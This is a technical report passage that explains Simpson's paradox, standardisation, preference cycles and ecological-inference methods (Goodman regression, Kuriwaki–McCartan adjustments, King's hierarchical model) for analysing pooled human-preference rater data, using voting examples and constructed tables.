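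The US House of Representatives vote that passed the Civil Rights Act on 2 July 1964 is a well-known example. Voteview's *Key Vote 88th Congress > House > Vote 182*, a page in a database of congressional votes, gives the result as 289 to 126. The table shows the votes in favour, where the South is the eleven states of the former Confederacy and the North is all other states.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
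|---|---|---|
| North | 145 of 153 (95%) | 136 of 160 (85%) |
| South | 8 of 91 (9%) | 0 of 11 (0%) |
| Whole House | 153 of 244 (63%) | 136 of 171 (80%) |

In each region Democrats were more likely than Republicans to support the Act, but in the House as a whole Republicans were more likely to support it. Almost all Southern members opposed the Act, and they made up 37% of the Democrats who voted but only 6% of the Republicans. The difference between the parties in the South was small enough for one vote to reverse it. If one of the eleven Southern Republicans had voted yes, their rate of support would have been 9.1%, just above the Southern Democrats' 8.8%.

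### Merging groups and changing levels

Andrew Gelman and colleagues found a different kind of reversal in *Rich State, Poor State, Red State, Blue State* (2007). In presidential elections of the time, richer states leaned Democratic, but richer voters leaned Republican. Income made a large difference to how people voted in poor states but very little difference in rich ones such as Connecticut.

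The House table counts individual members throughout. A comparison between states drops the individuals and uses only each state's average income and vote, as Robinson did with illiteracy. An identity from regression connects the two:

$$d_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,d_{\text{between}} + (1-\lambda)\,d_{\text{within}}.$$

For the House, $d_{\text{pooled}}$ is the Democrats' overall support minus the Republicans', and $d_{\text{within}}$ is an average of the same difference within each region. The slope between regions, $d_{\text{between}}$, uses only the regions' totals. Support was 90% in the North, where 49% of voting members were Democrats, and 8% in the South, where 89% were. That is a drop of about two points for each percentage point increase in the Democratic share. The weight $\lambda$ is the fraction of the variation in party that lies between regions, about 12%. Even with this small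 weight, the steep slope between regions contributes −25.3 points. The difference within regions contributes +8.5, for an overall gap of −16.8.

In the income example, most of the variation in income is between people in the same state, so $\lambda$ is small. Richer people still leaned Republican in the pool of all American voters, and the reversal appeared only in comparisons of state averages.

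### What merging cannot do

Suppose several groups of raters judge the same pair of responses. If group $g$ supplies a fraction $X_g$ of the comparisons and chooses A in a fraction $b_g$ of them, the accounting identity says that the pooled share of A is $p = \sum_g X_g b_g$. The fractions $X_g$ add up to one, so

$$p - \tfrac12 = \sum_g X_g\left(b_g - \tfrac12\right).$$

If every group prefers A, every term in the sum is positive, so the pooled share also favours A, however many groups there are and however unevenly the developer recruited them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) explains that a pooled rate always lies between the lowest and highest group rates. So if 58% of pooled choices favour A, at least one group chose A at least 58% of the time.

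The House vote is consistent with this limit, since the Democrats' 63% lies between 9% and 95%. The reversal arises because the two parties' averages weight the regions differently. In preference data, the simplest way for this to happen is for the win rates of two responses to come from different pairs or prompts, judged by different mixes of raters.

### Two styles and a baseline

In a constructed example, a developer wants to know whether raters prefer style P or style Q. The developer compares each style with the same baseline response, but never compares the two directly. Of the two groups of raters, group 1 might be crowd workers and group 2 experts who are harder to impress. The table shows how often each style beat the baseline.

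| | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 64 of 80 (80%) |
| Group 2 | 32 of 80 (40%) | 6 of 20 (30%) |
| Pooled | 50 of 100 (50%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

P does ten points better than Q in both groups, but Q does twenty points better in the pool because group 1 likes both styles much more than group 2 does and made most of Q's comparisons but few of P's. This imbalance could easily happen if a developer tested P with one vendor and Q with another.

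A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the pooled data produces the same wrong ranking. With the baseline's score set to zero, each style's score is the log odds of its pooled share, which is 0 for P and $\ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$ for Q. The model therefore predicts that Q would win 70% of direct comparisons with P. Fitting each group separately would put P ahead by 0.81 in group 1 and by 0.44 in group 2. If each group follows its own Bradley–Terry model, P would win 69% of direct comparisons in group 1 and 61% in group 2. A developer who asked both groups to compare P with Q directly would then find P ahead whatever the mix of raters, because the pooled result would be a weighted average of those two percentages.

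If group 1 supplies a fraction $x_P$ of P's comparisons and $x_Q$ of Q's, the pooled shares are $0.4 + 0.5x_P$ and $0.3 + 0.5x_Q$, so Q leads only when $x_Q$ exceeds $x_P$ by more than 0.2. That threshold is P's lead within each group (10 points) divided by the difference between the groups' approval of either style (50 points). A small preference is therefore easy to reverse when one group approves of both styles much more often than the other group does. No mix could reverse the order if P's lowest rate in any group were higher than Q's highest.

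The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations by Pavlides and Perlman (2009) which suggest that a randomly generated table shows a reversal less than 3% of the time. It adds that this figure depends on whether the sampling assumptions are sensible and on how many ways researchers can divide their data. Preference data may not fit those assumptions, because when a developer recruits raters through different vendors for different projects, the mix of raters varies with the responses they judge.

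### Giving each group a fixed weight

The remedy is standardisation, which means calculating each style's rate in each group, then averaging those rates with the same group weights for both styles. With equal weights, P scores $(90+40)/2 = 65\%$ and Q scores $(80+30)/2 = 55\%$. In the House vote, if both parties had the regional mix of all voting members, Democratic support would be 74% and Republican support 64%.

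The weights can be unequal. A developer who expects 80% of users to resemble group 2 could give that group a weight of 0.8, which makes the shares 50% and 40%. P leads by 10 points whatever the weights, because both groups prefer it by that margin. If the groups disagreed about which style was better, the order could depend on the weights, and choosing the weights would mean deciding whose preferences count for more.

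Standardisation also makes the estimate less precise, because it relies on small cells such as the 20 comparisons of Q in group 2. If all 200 comparisons are independent, P's standardised lead of 10 points has a standard error of about 7, so it could well be due to chance. Q's misleading lead of 20 points in the pooled data is almost three times its standard error. Someone who looked only at statistical significance would trust the wrong result. Ten times as many comparisons would reduce the standard error of P's lead to about 2 points.

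Standardisation requires each group's rates, which anonymous comparisons do not provide. Suppose the developer knows only that group 1 made 20% of P's comparisons and 80% of Q's. The Duncan–Davis bounds then put P's equally weighted share between 31% and 69%, and Q's between 44% and 81%. The developer would know that the group mixes differ enough to cause a reversal, but not whether one had occurred.

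### Which table to trust

The table divided by group gives the right answer about P and Q, but that is not always so. Pearl (2013), in *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, recounts how Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick showed in 1981 that the divided table can be right for one study and the pooled table for another, even when the numbers are the same. The right choice depends on what caused what, which no statistical test of the numbers can determine.

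The divided table is correct when a single grouping variable satisfies Pearl's back-door criterion. This means that the treatment must not affect which group a person belongs to, and the grouping must account for every link between the treatment and the outcome other than the treatment's own effect.

In the P and Q example, the treatment is the style and the outcome is the rater's choice. Raters belonged to their groups before they saw any response, so the style cannot have changed the group. The group did affect which style raters were likely to see and how generously they judged it. If nothing else influenced both, the developer should compare styles within groups. Under Pearl's "sure-thing" theorem, an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup also makes it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. Switching from Q to P does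 not change who the users are, so if it would please more people in each group, it would please more people overall.

The next constructed example has a different causal structure. A developer randomly assigns 100 raters to compare P with the baseline and 100 to compare Q with it, then groups the raters by whether they read the response to the end. P is shorter than Q, so more raters finish it.

| | P | Q |
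|---|---|---|
| Finished reading | 48 of 80 (60%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Stopped early | 4 of 20 (20%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Pooled | 52 of 100 (52%) | 38 of 100 (38%) |

Here the pooled table is correct, even though Q has the higher rate both among raters who finished and among those who stopped early. People like P partly because it is short, and splitting raters by whether they finished removes that advantage from the comparison.

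An analyst needs a reason for each trait used to divide the raters, because adding more traits does not necessarily make the conclusions more reliable. In a hypothetical case from Pearl, students who smoke get higher grades than those who don't. Adjusting for age reverses the difference, and adjusting for parents' income as well reverses it again.

Pooled figures are enough to answer some questions that do not involve causes. The totals in the House table correctly describe how the members of each party voted, and a pooled share correctly describes the labels in a dataset. Either figure can mislead when someone uses it to say what would happen with a different mix of people.

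### What random assignment guarantees

According to a theorem in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reversal requires the group to be related to both the treatment and the outcome. If the developer assigns items to raters at random, the rater's group is unrelated to the style, apart from chance. Both styles then get the same mix of raters on average, and P's advantage in each group carries over to the pool. Random assignment works even for traits nobody recorded, so it is especially useful for anonymous data. It does not help with groups that form after the rater has seen the response, such as raters who finished reading it.

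Chance can still produce unequal mixes in a particular sample. Suppose half of all raters belong to group 1. If 100 raters judge P once each and 100 others judge Q once each, the probability that group 1's share is more than 20 points higher for Q is about 0.2%. If instead five raters judge P 20 times each and five others judge Q 20 times each, the probability is 17%, because the same number of comparisons comes from only ten raters instead of 200. The developer can avoid the problem by having every rater judge both styles equally often.

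Equal mixes preserve the order of P and Q but not the size of the gap between them. With the same number of comparisons from each group, the pooled shares would be 65% and 55%, and the fitted gap would be 0.42. Disagreement has again shrunk the gap, which is smaller than in either group 1 (0.81) or group 2 (0.44). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the general result, which I. J. Good and Yashaswini Mittal proved in 1987. When the mixes are equal, most common measures of association in the pool must lie within the range of the groups' values, but the log odds ratio need not. This exception matters for Bradley–Terry scores because they are measured in log odds.

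This exception can even reverse the order of two responses when a model links them only through a chain of others. In a constructed example with reference responses A and B, three groups of equal size each compare P with A, A with B, and B with Q, and every group judges each of these pairs equally often.

| | P beats A | A beats B | B beats Q | P's fitted lead over Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 10% | 10% | 99% | +0.20 |
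| Group 2 | 10% | 99% | 10% | +0.20 |
| Group 3 | 99% | 10% | 10% | +0.20 |
| Pooled | 39.7% | 39.7% | 39.7% | −1.26 |

The last column adds up the log odds of the three shares in each row. The log odds of a 99% share outweigh those of two 10% shares, but pooling turns all three into moderate shares below one half. P therefore scores higher than Q in every group but lower in the pooled data, although the mix of raters never changes. These shares are extreme, and direct comparisons of P with Q would expose the error.

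A complete design, in which every pair receives the same number of comparisons from the same mix of raters, rules out this reversal. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores in such a design follow the order of the Borda counts. The pool's Borda count for a response is the average of the groups' Borda counts, weighted by group share, so if every group's scores put P above Q, the pooled scores do too.

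### An average that hides a fall

Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, report a related effect across types of question rather than groups of raters. They trained three language models on preference pairs meant to reduce gender bias, then tested whether the training affected other kinds of bias using BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions about people from different social groups. Half the questions are ambiguous, so the right answer is "unknown" or similar, and the other half give enough information for a definite answer. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on questions about physical appearance.

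| Model | Ambiguous questions | Questions with enough information | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

Overall accuracy improved in all three models, while all three became worse at admitting that they could not know the answer. Paraschou and colleagues link this to Simpson's paradox, but a strict reversal would require accuracy to fall on both types of question. Here the overall change is roughly the average of a fall and a larger rise. (Mistral's is slightly below the average because the model often gave no valid answer before training, which shifted the weights of the two types.)

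The finding is still a warning for anyone who evaluates a reward model on pooled comparisons. The model's overall agreement with raters can improve while its agreement with one group gets worse, even when the test set has a fixed mix of raters. Standardisation would not reveal this, because the standardised figure is also an average, so the developer would have to look at each group's result separately.

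### Majorities that run in a circle

Pooled preferences can also form a cycle in which most raters prefer response A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) describes a population with three types of rater. One type ranks the responses A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. If each type makes up a third of the raters, each majority in the cycle is two thirds of the raters.

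Pásztor and colleagues show that when pooled preferences form a cycle, the winner depends on which comparison is missing from the data. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in two thirds of comparisons, but the dataset never compares A with C. The Bradley–Terry model converts each two-thirds share into a score gap of 0.69, so it puts A 1.39 points above C and predicts that A would win 80% of their comparisons, when A would actually win 33%. If the comparison of A with B is missing instead, B gets the highest score, and if B with C is missing, C does. With equal numbers of all three comparisons, the scores are equal.

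This cycle is not Simpson's paradox. The three types of rater disagree on every pair, so they share no preference that merging could reverse, and the pooled share for each pair is accurate. The cycle also doesn't depend on unequal mixes of raters, so standardisation would not remove it. Correcting for who judged P and who judged Q can help a developer, but no correction can produce a response that a majority prefers to each of the others when none exists.

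Pásztor and colleagues also looked for cycles in a preference model built from HelpSteer2. They trained a separate reward model for each of five attributes, such as correctness and verbosity, and treated the attributes as if they were five raters. For each prompt they compared 20 responses from four language models, and they found cycles for 57% of the prompts. Majority votes among criteria can therefore often produce cycles, which is a reason to expect cycles among raters who weigh those criteria differently, but the result does not measure how common cycles are among people.

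A cycle can reveal more about raters than most anonymous data do. A rater with a fixed ranking must agree with either one or two of the statements "A is better than B", "B is better than C" and "C is better than A", so the three pooled shares cannot add up to more than two. In the population with three equal types, they add up to exactly two, which is possible only if every rater agrees with two of the statements. Only the three rankings described by Pásztor and colleagues meet that condition, and the pooled shares imply that each type makes up one third of the population. This conclusion assumes that each rater's ranking is fixed. If raters' choices can vary, the same data could come from a population of identical people who each choose A over B, B over C and C over A two times out of three.

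## Ecological regression across batches with different mixes of raters

The Duncan–Davis bounds for a mixed batch are often too wide to show which way a group leans. Ecological regression, also called Goodman's regression, instead gives a single estimate by comparing batches with different group shares. The statistician Leo Goodman described it in 1953, in the same issue of the *American Sociological Review* as the Duncan–Davis paper.

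The analyst plots each batch as a point, with its group share on the horizontal axis and its pooled share on the vertical axis. The analyst then draws the best-fitting straight line. A batch at 0% would contain nobody from the group, so the line's height there is the estimate for everyone else. The line's height at 100% is the estimate for the group.

In the first of two constructed batches of equal size, the group makes 20% of the comparisons and 58% of all choices favour response A. In the second, the group makes 60% of the comparisons and 44% of all choices favour A. The pooled share choosing A falls by 14 points while the group's share of comparisons rises by 40, so the line through the two batches drops 0.35 points for each point of group share. The line reaches 65% at a group share of zero and 30% at a group share of 100%. The regression therefore estimates that the group chooses A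 30% of the time and everyone else 65%, a gap of 35 points. These estimates fit both batches exactly, since $0.2 \times 0.30 + 0.8 \times 0.65 = 0.58$ and $0.6 \times 0.30 + 0.4 \times 0.65 = 0.44$.

### The same line without a gap

Now suppose that within each batch the group and everyone else choose A equally often, 58% of the time in the first batch and 44% in the second. The batch totals are the same as before, but here something about the second batch, such as its instructions, made all its raters choose A less often. Over both batches, the group still chooses A less often than everyone else, 47.5% against 53.3%, but only because most of its comparisons come from the second batch.

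Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990), in *Ecological Regression and Voting Rights*, call this second account the neighborhood model and contrast it with the "constancy assumption" behind ecological regression, that each group behaves the same way everywhere apart from random variation. Their paper came out of a trial over the electoral districts of Los Angeles County, where the plaintiffs had to show that Hispanic and other voters preferred different candidates. Freedman and colleagues worked for the county's lawyers, whose case would be stronger if the gap between the groups were smaller, but their arithmetic doesn't depend on that.

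In the 1982 primary for sheriff, the regression line ran from 7.4% of registered voters supporting the main Hispanic candidate in a precinct without Hispanic registrants to 18.4% in an entirely Hispanic one. For a precinct with 50 Hispanic registrants and 450 others, the line predicts 42.5 votes. Ecological regression credits Hispanic voters with 9.2 of those votes, and the neighborhood model, using the same line, with 4.25. In one congressional primary, ecological regression put support for a Hispanic candidate at 88% among Hispanic voters and 27% among others. The neighborhood model put it at 57% and 47%. (For a state assembly candidate, ecological regression estimated Hispanic support at 231%, which Freedman and colleagues assure readers is not a typing error.)

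Freedman and colleagues conclude that precinct totals cannot seriously test either model. But *Sixty Years of Goodman's Identity* (2018) argues that regression can test the neighborhood model if the groups' rates vary at random from place to place. With raters, the dispute is often about whether that variation is random.

The choice of model matters less when batches are nearly homogeneous. Ansolabehere and Rivers (1995), in *Bias in Ecological Regression*, prove that the overall gap under the neighborhood model is always the regression's gap multiplied by

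$$\frac{\sigma_X^2}{\bar X(1-\bar X)},$$

where $\bar X$ is the group's share of all comparisons and $\sigma_X^2$ is the variance of its share across batches. In the constructed example this factor is one sixth, which turns 35 points into 5.8. With group shares of 5% and 95%, it would be 0.81, and the two models would nearly agree.

### Coarsening at random

Goodman's regression does not need a group to choose identically in every batch. Kuriwaki and McCartan give a weaker condition, coarsening completely at random:

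$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid X, N] = \mathbb{E}[b], \qquad \mathbb{E}[w \mid X, N] = \mathbb{E}[w].$$

As before, $b$ and $w$ are the shares of the group's and everyone else's choices that favour A, and $N$ is the number of comparisons in the batch. "Coarsening" refers to the information lost when individual choices become a total. $b$ and $w$ may vary from batch to batch, but on average they must not rise or fall with the group's share of the batch or with the batch's size. The condition on size, which is easy to overlook, would fail if a developer sent its largest orders to the cheapest vendor and that vendor's raters rushed.

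The condition failed in North Carolina in 1968, when white voters in the lowland counties, which had many Black residents, supported George Wallace more than white voters in the mountains did. The regression line therefore slopes up, and extending it to an entirely Black county gives the false result that Black voters were his strongest supporters. In South Carolina the line slopes down, which is the right direction, but this doesn't prove the condition held, because Kuriwaki and McCartan measure Wallace's votes as a share of all voting-age adults, so lower Black turnout also pulls the line down.

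Ansolabehere and Rivers work out how large the error is when the condition fails. In this report's notation, the regression's estimate of the gap $b-w$ differs from the true overall gap by

$$\frac{\bar h}{\bar X(1-\bar X)}\Big[(1-\bar X)\,s_b+\bar X\,s_w\Big]-\frac{\sigma_h^2}{\sigma_X^2}\,s_h.$$

Here $s_b$ and $s_w$ are the slopes of $b$ and $w$ against the group share. $h = X(1-X)$ measures how mixed a batch is and has mean $\bar h$ and variance $\sigma_h^2$, and $s_h$ is the slope of the gap against $h$. If the neighborhood model is true in the two-batch example, $s_b$ and $s_w$ are both −0.35 and $s_h$ is zero. The error is then $(0.20/0.24)\times(-0.35)=-0.29$, which is the difference between gaps of −35 and −5.8 points.

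The formula is useful even to an analyst who knows only the direction of these slopes. Suppose A is the reply that affirms the user's faith, and both religious and secular raters choose it more often in batches with more religious raters. Then $s_b$ and $s_w$ are positive, and the regression exaggerates the gap unless the gap is much larger in mixed batches. Ansolabehere and Rivers also show that the errors for the two groups always go in opposite directions and that the smaller group's error is larger. In the two-batch example, the group's estimate is 17.5 points too low and everyone else's is 11.7 points too high.

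The condition becomes easier to defend if it only has to hold among similar batches. Let $Z$ stand for a batch's recorded covariates, such as its vendor, language and instructions. Coarsening at random then requires

$$\mathbb{E}[b \mid Z, X, N] = \mathbb{E}[b \mid Z],$$

and the same for $w$. Religious raters in Brazil may differ from religious raters in France, as long as, within each country, their average choice does not depend on how many religious raters the batch contains or how large it is.

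McCartan and Kuriwaki add a version of the assumption for individuals that is stricter but often easier to judge. Under this version, once an analyst knows a person's group and the batch's covariates, knowing the person's batch does not change the expected choice. Judging whether this holds for raters means considering how they ended up in one batch rather than another.

### Adjusting for recorded differences

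A constructed example with two vendors shows how covariates change the result. All four batches are the same size.

| Batch | Vendor | Group share | Pooled share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First | 20% | 46% |
| 2 | First | 40% | 42% |
| 3 | Second | 60% | 62% |
| 4 | Second | 80% | 56% |

Within each vendor, the pooled share choosing A falls as the group's share of raters rises. A single line through all four points slopes the other way and makes the group seem to like A more, with estimates of 64% for the group and 39% for everyone else.

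Kuriwaki and McCartan's procedure has three steps. The first is to regress the pooled share on the group shares and on each covariate multiplied by the group shares. With $Z=0$ for the first vendor and $Z=1$ for the second, the equation is

$$T = \gamma_1 X+\gamma_2(1-X)+\gamma_3 ZX+\gamma_4 Z(1-X),$$

and the four batches give coefficients of 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30. In the second step, the analyst predicts each batch's pooled share as if it contained only the group, leaving its vendor unchanged. The prediction is 30% for the first vendor's batches and 50% for the second's. In the third step, the analyst averages these predictions, weighting each batch by the number of comparisons the group made in it. The result for the group is 44%. Repeating the last two steps for everyone else gives 59%.

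The group now appears to choose A less often, by 20 points at the first vendor, 30 at the second and 15 overall. The overall gap is smaller than either vendor's because the group made most of its comparisons at the second vendor, where A is more popular with everyone.

According to Kuriwaki and McCartan, some scholars avoided covariates in voting rights cases because the courts asked only whether groups voted differently, not why. Someone studying raters might similarly worry that adjusting for the vendor removes a real part of the difference between groups. The third step restores that part, so 44% and 59% are estimates of what the two groups actually chose, including the effect of working for different vendors.

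The multiplied terms let a vendor affect the two groups differently. Without them, the equation would give the second vendor the same effect on both groups' shares, but the coefficients show a rise of 20 points in one group and 30 in the other. The equation needs no squares or logarithms of the group share $X$ because, under coarsening at random, the accounting identity makes the average pooled share a straight line in $X$ for any fixed values of the covariates.

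This gives a partial test of the assumption, since a curve among batches with the same covariates would be evidence against it. McCartan and Kuriwaki propose such a test but warn that it may have little power and does not measure the size of the bias. It would miss the neighborhood model whenever the two groups' common rate changes linearly with the group share, because the pooled shares then do too. The equation in the four-batch example has as many coefficients as there are batches, so it would fit any totals and cannot test the assumption.

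### What the doubly robust estimator adds

A vendor is a yes-or-no covariate. Raters' pay or the length of the prompts might affect choices nonlinearly, or only in combination with something else. Kuriwaki and McCartan's second procedure therefore includes many transformed versions of each covariate and uses a penalty to keep the coefficients small. The penalty helps keep the regression from fitting noise, but it introduces some bias of its own.

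To correct this, they calculate a weight for each batch so that a weighted average of the pooled shares would by itself estimate the group's average. They then add a weighted average of the regression's errors (the observed pooled shares minus the predicted ones) to the regression's estimate. This correction averages out to zero if the regression has the right form, and it removes the bias if the regression is wrong but the weights are right. With enough batches, the estimate is therefore close to the truth if either the regression or the weights are right, which is why statisticians call the method doubly robust.

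Both parts still rely on coarsening at random. The method protects against misjudging the shape of pay's effect, but only if the analyst has recorded pay. It also needs many batches. McCartan and Kuriwaki apply it to air pollution in 31,853 American postal areas, with 5,852 coefficients. A developer with four vendors and ten languages has at most 40 vendor-language combinations, enough to adjust for only a few covariates.

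### When the mix hardly varies

Even if coarsening at random holds, the estimate is imprecise unless the group's shares in the batches are far enough apart. In the two-batch example, the group's estimate is twice the second pooled share minus the first. If each batch contains 1,000 independent comparisons, the estimate's standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. If the group shares were 10% and 20% instead of 20% and 60%, the estimate would be nine times the second pooled share minus eight times the first, and its standard error would be about 19 points. Estimates below zero or above 100% could then occur by chance. With many batches, though, an estimate outside the Duncan–Davis bounds suggests that coarsening at random has failed.

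One unusual batch can also tilt the whole regression line. Kuriwaki and McCartan simulated 20 precincts in which a group made up a small part of the population and about 50% of its members chose a given outcome. They then added one precinct that was 90% group members, all of whom chose the outcome. The group's true overall rate rose only to 53%, but the regression's estimate was off by more than 40 points. Adding a covariate that distinguished this precinct brought the estimate for the other precincts back to 51%. In preference data, the unusual batch might be one that a developer commissioned from a specialist vendor to get more raters from a particular group.

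Adjusting for covariates can leave too little variation to fit the regression line reliably. Kuriwaki and McCartan suggest that the share of a county's population enslaved in 1860 might explain why white support for Wallace varied. But that share predicts the county's Black population in 1968 so closely that adjusting for it would make the regression highly unstable. Statisticians use the term "positivity" for the requirement that enough variation remain after adjustment.

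The same conflict arises with batches of comparisons. If each country supplies only one batch, adjusting for country removes all the variation in group share. A developer therefore needs several batches per country, with different mixes of raters. If a vendor balances every project by gender, the gender mix doesn't vary across batches even before any adjustment.

### How strong an unrecorded difference would have to be

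Analysts can seldom be sure that they have recorded every covariate that matters. McCartan and Kuriwaki therefore calculate how far an unrecorded one could move the estimate:

$$|\text{bias}| \le \rho\,S\,C_\gamma\,C_\alpha.$$

The scale $S$ comes from the data. $C_\gamma^2$ is the fraction of the remaining variation in pooled shares that the missing covariate would explain, and $C_\alpha$ grows, roughly, with how much of the remaining variation in group shares it would explain. The correlation $\rho$ is at most 1, so an analyst who knows nothing about it can use 1 as the worst case. A missing covariate causes bias only if it is related to both the choices and the mix of raters. If one vendor's instructions favour longer answers but its group shares are like those of other vendors, the instructions add noise but no bias.

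To judge how strong an unrecorded factor could plausibly be, the analyst can leave out each recorded covariate in turn and measure how much it would have mattered had it not been recorded. In the pollution study, McCartan and Kuriwaki estimated that among people earning under $20,000 a year, those who were not white breathed air with 2 micrograms more fine particles per cubic metre than those who were white. An unrecorded factor that explained a little over 3% of the remaining variation on each side could account for the whole difference. A factor as strong as education, poverty or population density would probably not reverse the difference, but one as strong as geographic location easily could.

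Such benchmarks can inform judgement about a missing factor, but they do not limit its actual strength. In Kuriwaki and McCartan's analysis of the Wallace vote, the estimate put white support about 10 points below everyone else's, when it was actually higher. Leaving state out of the analysis could have moved the estimate by nearly 100 points, so a missing factor much weaker than state would be enough to explain the error.

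Ansolabehere and Rivers use a simpler sensitivity analysis, based on plausible ranges for the slopes $s_b$ and $s_w$. In a 1982 county election in South Carolina, regression over 24 precincts estimated that support for a Black candidate was 65 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. They thought it plausible that for each percentage-point increase in a precinct's share of Black voters, white support rose by 0.2 to 0.8 points and Black support by 0.1 to 0.2. If both relationships are linear, these ranges reduce the estimated gap to between 20 and 52 points. A developer could do the same for raters, but would need some basis for the ranges, such as a small sample with raters' identities recorded.

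### Which batches of comparisons qualify

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) notes that preference datasets typically contain only prompts, responses and labels, so they lack the covariates these methods need. Records of pay, recruitment and instruction wording, if anyone kept them, may be in a vendor's files or an appendix.

Small differences in the task between batches can produce large errors in the estimated gap between groups. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) found that changing the task design moved the share of positive labels human raters gave for offensive language and hate speech by about 3 percentage points. Suppose a difference of that size separates two batches, one group makes up 40% of raters in the first and 50% in the second, and the groups choose alike within each batch. The regression line would then show a false gap of 30 points between the groups.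 If the group's shares were 20% and 60%, the false gap would be 7.5 points.

Researchers may recruit different kinds of people for different languages. For *CARE* (2025), a dataset about cultural awareness, they recruited native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese. Five of the Japanese raters were workers who had lived abroad, and all the other raters were international students. Everyone earned $18 an hour, so a difference between the languages could reflect occupation but not pay. Pay varies more in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), which used two vendors. One of them, Scale AI, bases pay on the project, the skills required and the local cost of living. If better-paid projects attract different people from the same group, adjusting for group membership will not make the batches comparable.

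The instructions given to raters also affect which model is more believable. If raters must apply a detailed rubric, two groups in the same batch may well choose alike, and differences between batches may come from the rubric, which is close to the neighborhood model. Zhang and colleagues gave the Community Alignment raters no such rubric and told them to give their own opinions, which leaves more room for stable differences between groups. But they also encouraged raters to talk to the language model about something related to their values. Batches with different raters would therefore tend to contain different prompts, and a change in the pooled share could come from the raters or the prompts.

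Coarsening at random is most credible when the developer creates the differences in mix between batches. Suppose 2,000 raters have stated their religion and the developer assigns them to 50 batches. The developer chooses the proportion of religious raters in each batch at random, then draws the individuals at random. All batches use the same prompts, pay and instructions, and every rater judges the same number of pairs. A batch with many religious raters then contains, on average, the same kind of religious raters as a batch with few. Without equal workloads, a few busy raters could dominate a batch. In Community Alignment, the median rater completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249.

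A developer who can do this already knows each rater's group and could store it with the comparisons. The design is useful mainly when a promise of privacy rules that out, for example when a vendor assigns the raters and passes on only each batch's totals. Assigning prompts at random to whoever happens to be in each batch is not enough, because it balances the prompts but not the raters.

If researchers can't control which raters work on which batches, the best candidates are batches from one vendor, in one language and under one set of instructions, whose mix of raters changes over time. Whether these batches are credible evidence depends on why the mix changed. A public holiday that keeps some religious raters at home for a week may be harmless if they have the same preferences as the religious raters who keep working. A pay rise that attracts more graduates is a problem because it can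 change the kind of people in each group as well as the group sizes.

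## Hierarchical models for pooled totals, tested against known answers

Ecological regression gives no estimate for any single batch. The Duncan–Davis bounds apply to single batches but are often too wide to be useful. *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem* (King, 1997) combined the two in a hierarchical model. Such a model gives each batch its own unknown values, assumes that these values come from a common distribution, and estimates that distribution from all the batches together. Expert witnesses in American voting rights cases regularly use King's model and its successors.

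### From a line to an estimate

In the constructed batch from earlier, religious raters supply 40% of the comparisons and 58% of all choices favour the reply that affirms the user's faith. Rearranging the accounting identity gives

$$w = \frac{T}{1-X} - \frac{X}{1-X}\,b = 0.967 - 0.667\,b.$$

This is a straight line on a square with $b$ on the horizontal axis and $w$ on the vertical, running from 0.97 on the left edge to 0.30 on the right. The true pair of shares lies somewhere on it. Each batch has its own line, with a slope that depends on the batch's group share. King calls this a tomography plot, because medical scanners also reconstruct an image from lines that pass through it.

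King then assumes that the pairs $(b, w)$ all come from one truncated bivariate normal distribution. This is a bell-shaped surface over the square, cut off at the edges so that no share falls below zero or above one. Five numbers describe it: a mean and a standard deviation for each share, and their correlation.

Nobody observes the pairs, so the lines have to reveal where the hill is. As the statistician Cosma Shalizi explains in a review of King's book, most lines should pass near the peak, and the fitting procedure looks for the hill that makes the observed lines most probable. The spread of the pooled shares also carries information. Ignoring the truncation, their variance among batches with group share $X$ is

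$$\mathrm{Var}(T \mid X) = \sigma_b^2X^2 + 2\sigma_{bw}X(1-X) + \sigma_w^2(1-X)^2,$$

where $\sigma_b$ and $\sigma_w$ are the standard deviations and $\sigma_{bw}$ is the covariance. Batches made up almost entirely of the group show how much $b$ varies, batches with almost none of it show how much $w$ varies, and mixed batches add information about the correlation.

The model estimates a batch's shares by slicing the hill along the batch's line. Suppose the fitted means are 70% for religious raters and 45% for secular raters, both standard deviations are 10 points, and the correlation is zero. At these means, the pooled share for this mix would be 55%, but the actual share is 58%. The model divides the 3-point surplus between the groups and estimates their shares at 72.3% and 48.5%, which satisfy the identity. To get a group's average over all batches, King weights each batch's estimate by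 the number of group members in it.

The estimate for one batch depends heavily on the correlation. Keeping the means and standard deviations from this example gives:

| Correlation between $b$ and $w$ | Estimate of $b$ | 95% interval for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 68% | 49% to 87% |
| 0 | 72% | 56% to 89% |
| +0.8 | 73% | 65% to 80% |

The Duncan–Davis bounds for $b$ in this batch run from 0 to 100%, so the hill supplies all the extra precision.

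More batches can help estimate the correlation, but McCartan and Kuriwaki show that this requires the further assumption that, given the covariates, the spread and correlation of the shares do not depend on the group mix or batch size. Even if the hill were known perfectly, the intervals in the table would stay the same, because other batches add nothing to this batch's identity.

The analyst also has to choose the shape of the prior distribution. Elff (2008), in *Ignoramus Ignorabimus*, discusses a survey by the statistician Jon Wakefield that tried 13 priors, including King's, on party registration data from Louisiana. Elff questions whether the prior that performed best there would also perform best on other data.

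### Models that count choices

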